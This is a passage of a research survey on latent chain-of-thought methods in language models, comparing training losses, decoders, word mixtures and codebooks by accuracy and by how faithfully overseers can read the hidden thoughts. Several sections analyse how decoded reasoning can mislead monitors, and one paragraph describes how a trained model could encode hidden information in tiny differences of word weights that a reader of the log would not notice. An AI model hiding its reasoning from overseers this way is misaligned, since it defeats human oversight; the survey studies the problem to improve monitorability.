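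Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, set out to fix a failure they had found in Coconut. Accuracy generally improved as they went from one latent thought to four, but with five, training sometimes collapsed and accuracy fell to 12.5%. (They count the two vectors that Coconut puts in place of a written step as one thought.)

In a collapsed model, the thoughts were nearly identical. The average distance between them was 4.2, compared with 28.3 in a healthy model with five thoughts. They had also moved away from the centre of the token embeddings, and their top tokens were almost all numbers and no longer included operators. Wei and colleagues attribute the collapse to a lack of guidance, because Coconut's loss rewards the right output but doesn't specify which thought should hold which step.

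SIM-CoT makes that assignment. For the crossword problem, it works like this:

1. The model reads the question and produces three thoughts, z(1), z(2) and z(3), feeding each one back as Coconut does.
2. An auxiliary decoder with the same architecture as the model receives z(1) alone and learns to write "10 × 3 = 30". From z(2) it learns to write "5 × 8 = 40", and from z(3) "30 + 40 = 70".
3. The model itself learns to give the answer, 70, from the question and all three thoughts.
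4. After training, the developer removes the decoder, so the model runs exactly as fast as before. Anyone who wants to read the thoughts can plug it back in.

The step loss is

L(steps) = −sum over steps k and tokens j of ln p(token j of step k | z(k), earlier tokens of step k)

With this loss, the average distance between thoughts rose to 32.8, and training stayed stable with up to eight of them. Accuracy on GSM8k also improved for every model:

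| Model | Written reasoning | Coconut, without → with SIM-CoT | CODI, without → with SIM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42.7% | 36.6 → 44.8% | 42.0 → 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.4% | 33.2 → 42.2% | 52.7 → 56.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 71.5% | – | 60.8 → 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.7% | – | 61.1 → 64.1% |

On GPT-2, SIM-CoT with Coconut beats written reasoning while using 12 tokens and latent thoughts per problem instead of 28. On the 8B model, it uses 7 instead of 27 but scores 7.6 points lower than written reasoning.

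Some latent thoughts still end up similar to one another despite the loss. *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained the CODI version of SIM-CoT on GPT-2 and compared its six thoughts. The last three had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, against 0.59 for the first three. This is probably because 99% of the training problems have fewer than six steps, which leaves the last thoughts with no step to decode into.

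### What a decoder can add by itself

As evidence that the latent thoughts are readable, Wei and colleagues present decoded examples and the distances between thoughts. This evidence doesn't rule out that the decoder supplied part of the text, because an auxiliary decoder is itself a language model, and during training it sees the correct earlier tokens of a step when it predicts the next one (*teacher forcing*).

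Suppose z(1) contains only "10 × 3". The decoder can write "10 × 3 =" from the thought and then compute the 30 itself. The loss is as low as it would be if the thought contained the 30, so training doesn't favor thoughts that contain it. A person who reads "10 × 3 = 30" would conclude that the model had done the multiplication by that point, which may be false.

A decoder that also sees the question could solve the crossword problem from the question alone and ignore the thoughts. The text would then be a sensible solution with no connection to what the model computed, and the step loss would have almost no effect on the thoughts.

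This *decoder leakage* may get worse as the decoder gets stronger, because a stronger decoder needs less information from the thought. Wei and colleagues tried larger decoders with Llama 1B. Accuracy was 56.1% with a 1B decoder, 50.4% with a 3B one and 50.0% with an 8B one, compared with 52.7% for plain CODI. They suspect that the larger decoders' vectors are poorly matched to those of the smaller model. Leakage would also be consistent with these results, and answer accuracy can't show which explanation is right.

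### Hiding the question from the decoder

*Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses one model for both jobs. In its method, SELR, the model first produces latent thoughts and an answer. In a separate pass, it receives only the thoughts and an instruction to write out the reasoning they encode. It doesn't see the question or, in visual tasks, the image. If the decoded text for the crossword problem mentions a 10 and a 3, those numbers must have come from the thoughts or from a lucky guess. SELR closes only the larger of the two leaks, because the model can still multiply the numbers while decoding.

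The main tests used Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that takes images and text. Each training solution had three parts (a summary of the task, a caption for the image, and the reasoning), and the model had one latent thought for each. The table shows averages over six visual benchmarks.

| Version of the model | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.9% | 49.9 |
| Trained to write its reasoning | 61.3% | 218.8 |
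| Latent, answer loss only | 61.5% | 15.6 |
| Latent, decoding the whole chain at once | 63.7% | 15.7 |
| Latent, decoding one part per thought | 63.3–63.5% | 13.3–13.5 |

Adding the decoding loss raises the score from slightly below the original model's to slightly above it. Written reasoning is a weak baseline here, because training on these rigid three-part solutions made the model worse than the original. It is a much stronger baseline in arithmetic. On GSM8k, Llama-3.2-1B scored 64.1% when it wrote more than 150 tokens per question, and 42.5% with SELR's six latent thoughts. Coconut, which Zhao and colleagues retrained for the comparison, scored 30.8%.

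They also compared the decoded text with the reference solutions and with the output of Heima, an earlier method that trains three separate decoders of 8 billion parameters each. SELR's summaries and captions were closer to the reference than Heima's on every measure. The two methods were about equal on the reasoning part, with Heima slightly ahead on one measure of word overlap.

Decoded text can resemble a reference solution without describing what the model did. To test whether it does, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o rate from 0 to 1 how well the decoded reasoning fitted the model's final answer. In the version with the best average, the score was 0.53 when the answer was right and 0.24 when it was wrong. They take the gap as a sign that the text reflects genuine reasoning, but it could equally be a sign that the text is unreliable. A faithful record of faulty reasoning should fit the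 wrong answer it led to, so it should also score well. An overseer would most want to read the model's reasoning when the model is wrong. The low score suggests that in those cases the decoded text often describes something other than what produced the answer, or that the thoughts held no coherent reasoning to decode.

### The model's own output head or a separate decoder?

Leakage would disappear if the decoder were too simple to reason. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* comes close to this with its LOTUS method, which trains the thoughts through the model's own unembedding. LOTUS adds six blocks of 25 latent positions after the question, one block for each step of the solution. The model processes all the positions together, feeds their final states back in, and repeats this six times. Training then applies the unembedding to each state and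 rewards the corresponding token of the written step. In the crossword problem, the first positions of block 1 should decode to "10", "×", "3", "=" and "30".

This uses vocabulary projection as a training target. The projection is a single matrix, which can't multiply 10 by 3, so if "30" is the top-ranked word, the model's own layers produced it. The words are not fed back into the model, which generates its answer from the underlying states.

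Each position has a separate target, which could lead to incoherent readouts. The crossword problem has two multiplications, 10 × 3 and 5 × 8, that can come in either order. If the training solutions used both orders equally often, the best prediction would be half "10" and half "5" for the first position, and half "3" and half "8" for the third. The step loss would not prevent the top words from reading "10 × 8", which mixes the two multiplications. The paper replies that the model computes all the positions together, and that the answer loss favours combinations that lead to a correct answer.

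To compare this with a separate decoder, the paper trained a second version, LOTUS-aux. It has the same looped design, but its step loss goes through an auxiliary decoder that starts as a copy of the model. These are the results on GSM8k:

| Model | Written reasoning | CODI with SIM-CoT | LOTUS | LOTUS-aux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42.7% | 42.6% | 44.1% | 35.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.4% | 56.1% | 57.3% | 55.4% |
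| Llama 3.2 3B | 71.5% | 62.3% | 70.0% | 69.9% |

At 3 billion parameters, LOTUS's accuracy is within 1.5 points of written reasoning, while SIM-CoT's is more than nine points below it. LOTUS uses 150 latent positions, far more than the number of tokens in a typical solution, but processes them in parallel, so the thinking phase takes 133 milliseconds instead of 339. When the training solutions were full sentences instead of equations, accuracy was 68.1%, compared with 68.4% for written reasoning, and thinking took 141 milliseconds instead of 964. Accuracy fell to 49.7% with a single position per step, so the extra positions are necessary.

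The paper also measured how often the top token of each readout matched the reference solution:

| What produces the readout | Correct top token |
|---|---|
| LOTUS, the model's own unembedding | 70.9% |
| LOTUS-aux, decoder continuing from its own words | 64.5% |
| LOTUS-aux, decoder given the correct earlier words | 84.3% |
| LOTUS-aux, the decoder's output matrix without its layers | 12.4% |

The decoder scores 20 points higher when it is given the correct earlier words (teacher forcing). Those words come from the reference solution, which an overseer wouldn't have, so scores measured this way overstate what someone could read from the thoughts. The last row roughly shows how much the decoder's layers contribute, whether by translating or by reasoning. It somewhat overstates their contribution, because the decoder reads each block after a different repetition, while the bare matrix reads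 all the blocks at the end.

LOTUS can also show steps that the reference solution doesn't contain. When a problem had a second valid solution, numbers found only in that solution appeared among the top five tokens at some position 64% of the time. With 150 positions, some matches could occur by chance, but random numbers received far lower probabilities.

It is hard to explain why a version of LOTUS trained on the step loss alone ranked the correct token first only 9.1% of the time, since this loss rewards exactly that readout. The paper attributes the result to the missing answer loss, which would have tied the blocks together, but a failed training run would produce the same result.

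### From text to thoughts, and without any text

In the methods so far, the extra loss leads from a thought to words. Hu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *CoLT*, add one that runs the other way. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B, another model for images and text, to reason with three latent thoughts, using a decoder with 0.6 billion parameters and three extra losses:

- The forward loss has the decoder write the next reasoning step from the current thought.
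- The backward loss has the decoder read the text of an earlier step, and compares the direction of its final hidden state with that of the thought.
- The internal loss has a small network predict each thought from the one before it.

CoLT averaged 79.1% over eight visual benchmarks, compared with 75.7% for written reasoning, 69.5% for answering directly and 74.0% for SIM-CoT on the same model. It replaces about 140 written tokens with three thoughts, and generating a response takes about 0.3 seconds instead of more than 7. On four of the benchmarks, Hu and colleagues tested the losses separately:

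| Extra losses | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63.6% |
| Internal | 65.8% |
| Forward | 68.0% |
| Backward | 69.3% |
| Forward and backward | 71.9% |
| All three | 74.8% |

Without any extra loss, latent thoughts gave no advantage over the original model answering directly, which averages 63.9% on these four. Adding only the backward loss raised the score by 5.7 points, which is puzzling. In the published formula, the thought is a fixed target, so the gradient adjusts only the decoder and the loss shouldn't affect the score. Perhaps the code differs from the formula. Until someone clears this up, the experiment is weak evidence that a text-to-thought loss improves the thoughts.

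Larger decoders improved CoLT slightly, by 0.6 points for the largest, whereas they had made SIM-CoT worse. As evidence of readability, Hu and colleagues present two problems whose decoded thoughts describe sensible steps. Examples like these can't show whether the decoder translated the latent thoughts accurately or just guessed plausible steps.

PMPS, a method from Li and colleagues, uses hidden states instead of text as targets for the latent thoughts. As in CODI, the same model also learns to write out the solution, and its hidden states at the written tokens serve as the targets. Since there are many more tokens than thoughts, PMPS compares the hidden states with the thoughts through a set of learned categories called *prototypes*.

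1. A small network maps every written token's state and every latent thought into a shared space, and scores how similar each one is to each prototype.
2. An algorithm converts these scores into soft assignments. It makes all the prototypes carry about the same share, so that everything can't end up in one category.
3. Each written token is matched to the thoughts with similar assignments. Early in training, the matching also favours thoughts at the same relative place in the sequence.
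4. The loss rewards the thoughts for predicting the assignments of the tokens they match, and the tokens for predicting those of the thoughts.

No decoder writes a word at any stage, yet accuracy rises more than with SIM-CoT:

| Model and task | Written reasoning | CODI | SIM-CoT | PMPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, GSM8k | 42.5% | 40.9% | 42.1% | 44.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8k | 63.0% | 53.9% | 56.0% | 56.6% |
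| Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8k | 71.3% | 54.3% | 61.4% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH | 21.0% | 8.8% | – | 11.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, MATH | 38.6% | 17.6% | – | 19.6% |

On GSM8k, PMPS uses 12 to 13 tokens and thoughts, while written reasoning uses 31 to 33. On MATH, which consists of competition problems with longer solutions, PMPS uses 15 to 18 compared with 120 to 132, but the model loses about half its accuracy. SIM-CoT has no MATH result because it needs solutions that are divided into steps, and the MATH solutions aren't.

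### Does the answer follow the decoded reasoning?

Even a decoder that adds no information could show steps that the model never uses. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) tested for this directly. Its method, FLaRe, doesn't generate latent thoughts one after another.

First, an encoder learns to compress a written solution into eight vectors, and a decoder learns to restore the solution from them. A language model then learns to generate such vectors for a question, starting from random noise. If z is the compressed solution, training mixes the two as

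z(t) = (1 − t) × noise + t × z

and the model learns to predict z − noise, the direction from one to the other. For a new question, it follows its own predictions from t = 0 to t = 1, by default in 20 small steps. The same model then answers from the question and the resulting vectors. With only two steps, it reaches 57.4% on GSM8k in 68 milliseconds, while written reasoning reaches 59.3% in 267.

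The decoder can write bare equations from the vectors alone, or full sentences from the vectors and the question, which supplies the names and units that the equations lack. The sentences are easier for a person to follow but more prone to leakage, so the tests of readability use the equations.

Even without the question, the decoder can add details that are missing from the latent thought. In an early version of the system, using a fine-tuned decoder with 3 billion parameters instead of 1 billion raised the model's own accuracy from 40.8% to 47.1%. Ouali and colleagues suggest that a stronger decoder may let the encoder leave out details that the decoder can recover, giving the model an easier target. If so, the stronger decoder improves accuracy but makes the decoded text less trustworthy, because some of the details in the text were never in the latent thought.

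In the *reading test*, a question counts as a success if every intermediate result of the reference solution appears in the decoded text, in the right order. FLaRe succeeded on 46.0% of the questions after its main training, and on 48.6% after a second stage of training on those of its own thoughts that had decoded to correct answers. Coconut and CODI have no decoder, so Ouali and colleagues read their thoughts by vocabulary projection, counting only the top token. Coconut scored 19.1% and CODI 38.5%. A model without latent reasoning, read at six filler positions, scored 3.8%. The test is strict, since a correct solution by another route counts as a failure. Still, on about half of the questions, a person reading FLaRe's decoded text would not find all the expected steps in order.

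The *twin test* checks whether the model's answer depends on its thought. In one example, Ann is 9, her brother is twice as old, and the model has to work out the brother's age in three years, which is 21. In the twin question, Ann is 8, so the answer is 19. The researchers run the model on the twin question, save its thought, and insert it while the model answers the original question. If the model answers 19, it is using the inserted thought, and if it answers 21, it is relying on the question. They did this for 824 pairs.

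| Model | Follows the inserted thought | Same, if it can solve both questions |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Coconut | 7.3% | 19.2% |
| CODI | 31.8% | 68.4% |
| FLaRe, first stage | 39.7% | 91.4% |
| FLaRe, second stage | 37.3% | 76.1% |

The second column is the fairer measure because a model that gets the twin wrong has no correct thought to pass on. Such errors account for nearly all the cases in which FLaRe gave neither of the two answers.

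Ouali and colleagues combined the two tests on the pairs in which the changed number also altered an intermediate result. FLaRe's decoded thought showed the twin's values in about 81% of these pairs, and its answer was the twin's in 44%. When FLaRe gave the twin's answer, the decoded text showed the twin's values more than 90% of the time, compared with about 40% for CODI. This is the best evidence so far that decoded latent reasoning can match what a model acts on. It also weighs against serious leakage in this decoder, which received only the thought and still recovered the changed number. The decoded text is less reliable as a guide to the answer. On about 40% of the pairs, the text showed the twin's value but the model gave some other answer, mostly because the thought went wrong at a later step.

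The second stage raised accuracy from 55.3% to 59.1% and slightly improved results on the reading test, but it made the answers depend less on the thoughts. Given a thought from an unrelated question, the model still answered correctly 21.6% of the time, up from 5.9%. A developer who tracked only how often the thoughts decoded correctly would have missed this change.

The decoded text can also disagree with the model's answer when the model takes few refinement steps. After one step, the second-stage model answered 56.7% of the questions correctly, but its thoughts decoded to the correct answer on only 36.6%. So on at least a fifth of the questions, the model answered correctly while its decoded reasoning reached a wrong answer. After 20 steps, the decoded answers were correct more often than the model's own, at 62.6% compared with 59.1%.

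### Better supervision or better readability?

These losses usually make a latent model more accurate than the same model trained without them. The gains range from 0.6 points for SIM-CoT on GPT-2 with CODI to 11.2 points for CoLT's three losses together. At 3 billion parameters, LOTUS scores 63.3% without its step loss and 6.7 points higher with it. Readability in this sense doesn't seem to reduce accuracy relative to a model that has already given up written reasoning. Compared with written reasoning, most of the larger models are still less accurate on arithmetic, and LOTUS only roughly matches it.

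The gains probably come from the extra supervision rather than from readability. PMPS improves on SIM-CoT even though none of its losses trains thoughts to be decoded into words. SIM-CoT helps Coconut much more than it helps CODI, which already learns from the hidden states of a written solution and so has less to gain from another signal. LOTUS and LOTUS-aux are equally accurate at 3 billion parameters, yet the reference tokens rank first in a direct readout 70.9% of the time in one and 12.4% in the other.

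A cleaner test would train SIM-CoT's decoder on the same steps with each word replaced by a fixed, unrelated one. The thoughts would receive the same information about each step, but the decoded text would mean nothing to a person who didn't know the substitutions. If accuracy rose as much as it does with the original words, readability would be a by-product of the supervision.

Asking for too exact a translation reduces the model's accuracy. When Ouali and colleagues used 32 vectors per thought instead of eight, the decoder restored 99.4% of unseen written solutions word for word, up from 96.8%, but the model's accuracy fell from 47.1% to 25.4%. The more detail the vectors preserve, the more the model has to generate from the question. Across 66 versions of the encoder and decoder, how well they restored a solution was almost unrelated to how often the generated thoughts decoded to a correct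 answer (a correlation of −0.12).

The losses that use text also reward a thought for decoding into the reference solution, however the model solved the problem. In the crab problem described earlier, Coconut seemed to add three numbers at once where the reference solution took two steps. A step loss would train such a model to have thoughts that decode into those two steps. The model might then calculate in two steps, or it might still add all three numbers at once and also store the expected steps. The loss would be the same in both cases.

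## Does limiting latent thoughts to words or a codebook keep them readable?

An unrestricted latent thought can be any vector, so a person who wants to read it depends on a decoder, which may add details of its own. Developers can reduce this dependence by restricting which vectors may serve as thoughts. Some methods build each thought as a weighted mixture of word embeddings, so it corresponds to a list of words that already mean something to a person. Others make the model choose each thought from a codebook, a fixed list of vectors, so it corresponds to a number that needs an explanation.

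### A thought made of weighted words

Let e(w) be the embedding of word w and p(w) its weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The thought is then

z = sum of p(w) × e(w) over the vocabulary

In the four-token toy model, a thought that is 60% "cat" and 40% "dog" is 0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) = (0.6, 0.4). A written step would feed back only "cat", which is (1, 0), and lose the 40% "dog". All possible mixtures form the *convex hull* of the embeddings, which in the toy model is the four-sided area with the token vectors at its corners. The hidden state (2, 1), which Coconut would feed back, lies outside this area, so no mixture can reproduce it.

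*Soft Thinking* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) takes the weights from the model's next-word probabilities, as described earlier. It keeps only the most probable words (10 or 15 worked best) and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Once the marker that ends the reasoning becomes the most probable word, the model writes its answer as ordinary text.

They expect this to approximate an average over all the chains the model might have written:

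p(answer) = sum of p(word) × p(answer | word) ≈ p(answer | mixture)

Feeding a model a blend of two word vectors generally doesn't give the same result as running it on each word separately and averaging the answer probabilities. The two match if the answer's probability is a linear function of the input vector, which it generally isn't in a neural network. Suppose "cat" is (1, 0), "dog" is (0, 1), and a model answers "yes" whenever the first number of its input exceeds 0.8. If "cat" has a weight of 60% and "dog" 40%, running the words separately gives an average chance of "yes" of 60%. The blended vector is (0.6, 0.4), which never leads to "yes".

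Models have never seen mixtures in training, and long runs of them can send a model into endless repetition. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a rule called *Cold Stop*, which ends the reasoning after the word probabilities have had low entropy for a set number of steps in a row. With this rule, Soft Thinking beat written reasoning on average for all three models they tested:

| Model | Maths and science: written → soft | Tokens | Coding: written → soft | Tokens |
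|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 83.8 → 86.3% | 6,472 → 5,719 | 85.7 → 86.2% | 4,899 → 4,110 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81.3 → 83.0% | 4,995 → 3,875 | 83.2 → 84.1% | 4,744 → 3,834 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 81.3 → 82.4% | 4,486 → 3,683 | 83.1 → 83.8% | 4,472 → 3,741 |

The lengths cover only the problems that each method solved. The gains are fragile. About two thirds of QwQ's improvement in the first column comes from AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition questions. Zhang and colleagues also report results from the best combination of Cold Stop settings, which favours their method.

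The stopping rule may matter more than the mixtures. Without it, QwQ scored lower with Soft Thinking (73.3% on AIME and 57.0% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems) than with written reasoning (76.9% and 62.0%). A fair test would also apply the rule to written reasoning.

### Why the weights need a log

In one example, Zhang and colleagues have a model multiply 43 by 34 and record the top words and their weights at every step. At one point the model splits its weight between multiplying by 4 and multiplying by 30, with more on 4, then multiplies by 4. During exact calculation, nearly all the weight falls on one token. The top word from each step, read in sequence, forms a fluent solution of 96 tokens, compared with 157 for the written version.

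Such a log contains everything that the model feeds back from its last layer to its first. Someone who has only the vector is worse off. In the toy model, the thought (0.6, 0.4) has at least two recipes:

0.6 × cat + 0.4 × dog = (0.6, 0.4)

0.4 × run + 0.4 × cat + 0.2 × the = (0.6, 0.4)

The second recipe doesn't contain "dog". A thought with d numbers gives d equations for the weights, and requiring the weights to add up to 1 gives one more. A vocabulary of 50,000 words has 50,000 unknown weights, while d is usually a few thousand. If one recipe spreads its weight over more than d + 1 words, infinitely many other recipes give the same thought.

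Knowing that the model mixed 15 words can remove the ambiguity. Two different mixtures of 15 words can give the same vector only if some set of at most 30 token vectors is linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them cancels out. That is unlikely in a space with thousands of dimensions, though rounding could make two similar words hard to tell apart. It is much easier to save the 15 words and their weights when the model produces them than to search for them afterwards.

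A reader may lose little by looking only at the top word. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) found that models given a soft mixture of words rely mainly on the most probable one to predict what comes next. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues similarly found that replacing a mixture with its top word barely changes the hidden states. These findings are good for readability, but they also mean that the model is doing something very close to written reasoning.

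*LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* proposes adding randomness so that the model explores more. The Gumbel-Softmax trick draws a random number g(w) for every word and sets the weights to

p′(w) = softmax((ln p(w) + g(w)) / T)

where the temperature T controls how evenly the weight spreads. This improved results across eight benchmarks. For a log to stay accurate, it has to record the noisy weights p′, because these determine the next input.

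### Mixtures that training can turn into a code

Random mixtures also make reinforcement learning easier. The standard algorithms require a probability for each step so that they can make successful steps more likely. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) explains that a mixture with Gumbel noise has such a probability, while a hidden state fed back directly, as in Coconut, does not. Developers therefore have a practical reason to choose mixtures even if they don't care about readability. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to mixtures in this way. It also notes that models can process mixtures without extra training because the mixtures stay within the convex hull of the embeddings. Unfamiliar mixtures can still make the reasoning degrade or repeat, according to the same paper.

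Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Latent Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, keep an ordinary word in every thought. In their method, HRPO, the model samples a word as usual and also computes a mixture from its word probabilities. The next input is

a × e(word) + √(1 − a²) × i × mixture

The gates a and i each hold one value between 0 and 1 for every number in the vector. The values in gate a start close to 1. At a = 0.99, the factor √(1 − a²) is only 0.14, so the model first receives almost pure words and can then learn to use more of the mixture. The mixture's share rose steadily during training.

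HRPO does slightly better than ordinary reinforcement learning on written reasoning. With Qwen2.5-3B, it averaged 70.0% on five science and maths benchmarks and 38.0% on five sets of knowledge questions, compared with 69.1% and 36.7% for GRPO, a standard algorithm. With the 1.5B model, the averages were 61.7% against 60.7% on the science and maths benchmarks, and 33.7% against 30.7% for the best written-reasoning method on the knowledge questions. HRPO's responses also shortened more than GRPO's late in training.

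The gates explain part of this stability. When Yue and colleagues fed back hidden states directly, the model produced nonsense and earned no reward. With mixtures alone, it learned about as well as HRPO for the first few hundred steps, then its rewards collapsed and recovered only slowly.

HRPO's sampled words form a readable text, which sometimes switches between English and Chinese. But the text leaves out the mixture, whose influence grows during training. Because the gates act on each number separately, the combined input need not be a mixture of words. A log of the sampled word and the mixture's weights is still enough to rebuild the input exactly, because the gates depend only on that word and the model's fixed parameters.

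*LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (Deng et al., 2025) trains a model to generate whole chains of latent thoughts that match its distribution over the vocabulary. The chains are 2.7 to 5.5 times shorter, and the method outperforms earlier latent methods. Deng and colleagues conclude that each chain combines several lines of reasoning instead of compressing one. Their 2026 follow-up, Latent-GRPO, adds reinforcement learning with mixtures of the top words. According to *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*, Latent-GRPO excludes invalid samples from the learning signal and chooses the first token of the latent chain from the best correct path.

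Training of this kind could teach a model to encode other information in the weights it gives to words, since a reward for correct answers does not require those weights to keep their ordinary meaning. Soft Thinking doesn't raise this concern because it leaves the model unchanged. A trained model could learn to give "the" a weight of 0.031 when an intermediate result is even and 0.032 when it is odd. Fifteen weights of 16 bits each can hold more than 200 bits, not counting the choice of words. The log would still be exact, but a person reading it would see only a list of harmless words.

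### Adding words for what a mixture leaves out

*Beyond Tokens* (Lv, Wang and colleagues) argues that the convex hull is too restrictive because hidden states usually lie outside it. Its method, DyLaR, starts with the same mixture as Soft Thinking, then searches for words to describe what the mixture leaves out.

1. Subtract the mixture from the hidden state.
2. Apply the unembedding and softmax to the remainder, which gives a new set of word weights and a second mixture.
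3. Subtract the second mixture from the remainder and repeat. Two repetitions are enough in practice.
4. Add up all the mixtures, giving each later one a smaller maximum weight.

Number k of the extra mixtures, c(k), gets the weight

3e^(−k) / (1 + exp(−2 × length of c(k)))

For the toy state (2, 1), leaving out the normalisation as before, the calculation goes as follows:

| Vector to describe | run | cat | dog | the | Mixture | Weight |
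|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State (2, 1) | 66% | 24% | 9% | 0.4% | (0.90, 0.75) | 1 |
| First remainder (1.10, 0.25) | 45% | 35% | 15% | 4% | (0.77, 0.61) | 0.97 |
| Second remainder (0.33, −0.36) | 26% | 37% | 18% | 19% | (0.43, 0.44) | 0.31 |

The thought is the weighted sum 1.18 × run + 0.70 × cat + 0.30 × dog + 0.10 × the, which equals (1.78, 1.48) and lies outside the convex hull. DyLaR's thoughts are still combinations of word vectors with no negative weights, but they aren't proper mixtures, because with two repetitions the weights add up to between about 1.75 and 2.5 instead of 1. A developer can log these weights as easily as those of a proper mixture.

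The meaning of the extra words is less clear. In the toy example, the refinement doubles the mixture's length but barely brings its direction closer to the state's. Larger models pose another problem because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, they usually have separate matrices for embedding and unembedding. Their final hidden states and input embeddings therefore use different coordinates, so subtracting one from the other may not leave the unexpressed part of the thought.

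DyLaR uses these thoughts only when the model is uncertain. If the entropy of the next-word probabilities is below 0.1, the model writes an ordinary word. On four sets of knowledge questions, this raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 48.2% to 53.2% and cut the number of tokens by 9%. On four science and maths benchmarks, accuracy rose from 77.6% to 79.3% with 15% fewer tokens. Llama 3.1 8B improved by 3.8 points on the knowledge questions and 2.1 points on the science and maths benchmarks.

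Some of the written chains probably ran into a length limit. On HotpotQA, for example, they averaged exactly 512 tokens with both models, and a limit favours a method that needs fewer steps. Still, DyLaR also beat plain mixtures, by 70.4% to 68.3% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and by 36.1% to 29.6% on TriviaQA, which suggests that the additional words help.

To show that the model's reasoning is readable, Lv and colleagues print the top word at each step as it answers a question about the heaviest planet. The text correctly leads to Jupiter but contains fragments such as "we the Sun is not a planet". A reader can follow the argument, but the broken grammar suggests that the top words don't quite match what the model received.

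### Choosing each thought from a fixed list

*Vector quantisation* replaces a vector with the nearest entry in a codebook. Suppose the codebook has three entries, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 2). The squared distances from the state (2, 1) are 2, 4 and 1, so the state becomes code 3. Every other state closest to (2, 2) also becomes code 3, so the differences between these states disappear.

Training has to choose useful entries and also teach the network to work with them. With h for the original vector and c for its nearest entry, a typical loss is

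L = L(restore the input) + |fixed(h) − c|² + β |h − fixed(c)|²

where "fixed" means that the gradient does not change that vector. The second term moves the entry towards the vectors it represents, and the third moves the vectors towards their entry. Picking the nearest entry gives no useful gradient of its own, because a small change in h usually leaves the choice the same. Training therefore copies the gradient at c directly to h.

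Tamkin and colleagues applied the idea to the internal activations of ordinary transformers in *Codebook Features* (2023). They replaced the output of attention heads or feed-forward blocks with the sum of a few codes from a large codebook. This limited the network to a countable set of states at those points, which they hoped would make it easier to understand and control. They placed the codebooks just before each component adds its output to the hidden state, so the hidden state stayed continuous. The input embedding and the list of active codes would determine the whole hidden state if every attention head and feed-forward block had a codebook, but otherwise the list omits what the remaining components contribute.

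In methods for latent reasoning, the model generates codes one after another, as it would generate words, and each code becomes its next input. These methods vary in how closely they tie the codes to text.

### Codes that stand for stretches of text

In *Token Assorted*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025) first train an encoder that turns every 16 tokens of text into one of 1,024 codes, and a decoder that restores the text. They then fine-tune a language model on written solutions in which codes replace the beginning and the rest stays in words. The number of replaced tokens varies at random between 0 and 256.

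The method depends on this random variation. When codes replaced the whole solution, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 15.0% over seven sets of maths problems, compared with 37.9% when they replaced only part of it. A model trained to answer without any reasoning scored 9.6%. Su and colleagues suggest that the remaining words give the model something familiar to connect the codes to. However, partial replacement hides the opening of the solution from an overseer, which is where a plan is most likely to appear.

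They argue that the decoder addresses such safety concerns because it can turn the codes back into readable text. But it can't restore the text from a code alone. A code chosen from 1,024 options carries at most 10 bits, while 16 tokens of text with a perplexity of 4 carry 32 bits, or 2 per token. The decoder also receives a summary of the question, and it has to fill in the missing details from that summary or from its knowledge of typical solutions. A plausible decoded passage is therefore weak evidence of what the code contained.

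### Codes without an assigned meaning

Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, don't try to encode text at all. Their method, Abstract Chain-of-Thought, adds 64 new tokens to the vocabulary. Their names are just letters, and their embeddings start out random. The model writes up to 128 of them and then answers in words. Training has to give them a use:

1. Put the question, a written chain of thought, a sequence of codes and the answer into one text. The codes can attend to the written chain but the answer can't, so anything the answer learns from the chain has to pass through the positions of the codes.
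2. Remove the written chain. The model generates codes from the question alone and learns to give the right answer after them.
3. Repeat both steps until there have been three rounds.
4. Use reinforcement learning to make sequences of codes more likely if another model gives the resulting answers a high score.

In the first round, the codes in step 1 are random, so the codes themselves contain no information about the written chain. When the model produces the answer, it can still use information about the chain from the hidden states at the codes' positions. The code sequence is therefore only part of what the model can use, just as the words are only part of what it can use in written reasoning. The positions also allow the model to do more computation, whichever codes it writes there.

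Ramji and colleagues tested whether the order of the codes matters by shuffling them before the model answered. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 90.6% to 82.8%, close to the 82.4% it scored before any of this training. Cutting the sequence off after 32 codes lowered accuracy to 84.6%. They interpret the drop from shuffling as evidence that the model has learned to combine codes in a meaningful order. The drop does show that the answer depends on the order, but it could also occur simply because an unfamiliar sequence disrupts the model.

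In one study, a few codes appeared very often and many only rarely, much like words in a natural language. This suggests that the model reuses some codes in many situations, but a reader can't tell from these frequencies what any of the codes means.

### Codes made from pictures of reasoning

Discrete Latent Reasoning (DLR) again starts from written solutions. In *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) turn each solution into an image of its text and compress the image with an encoder built for reading documents. The encoder reduces a 2,048-token solution to at most 256 vectors, and the nearest of 10,000 codes then replaces each vector. They train this codebook on about a million solutions, together with a decoder that learns to restore the text.

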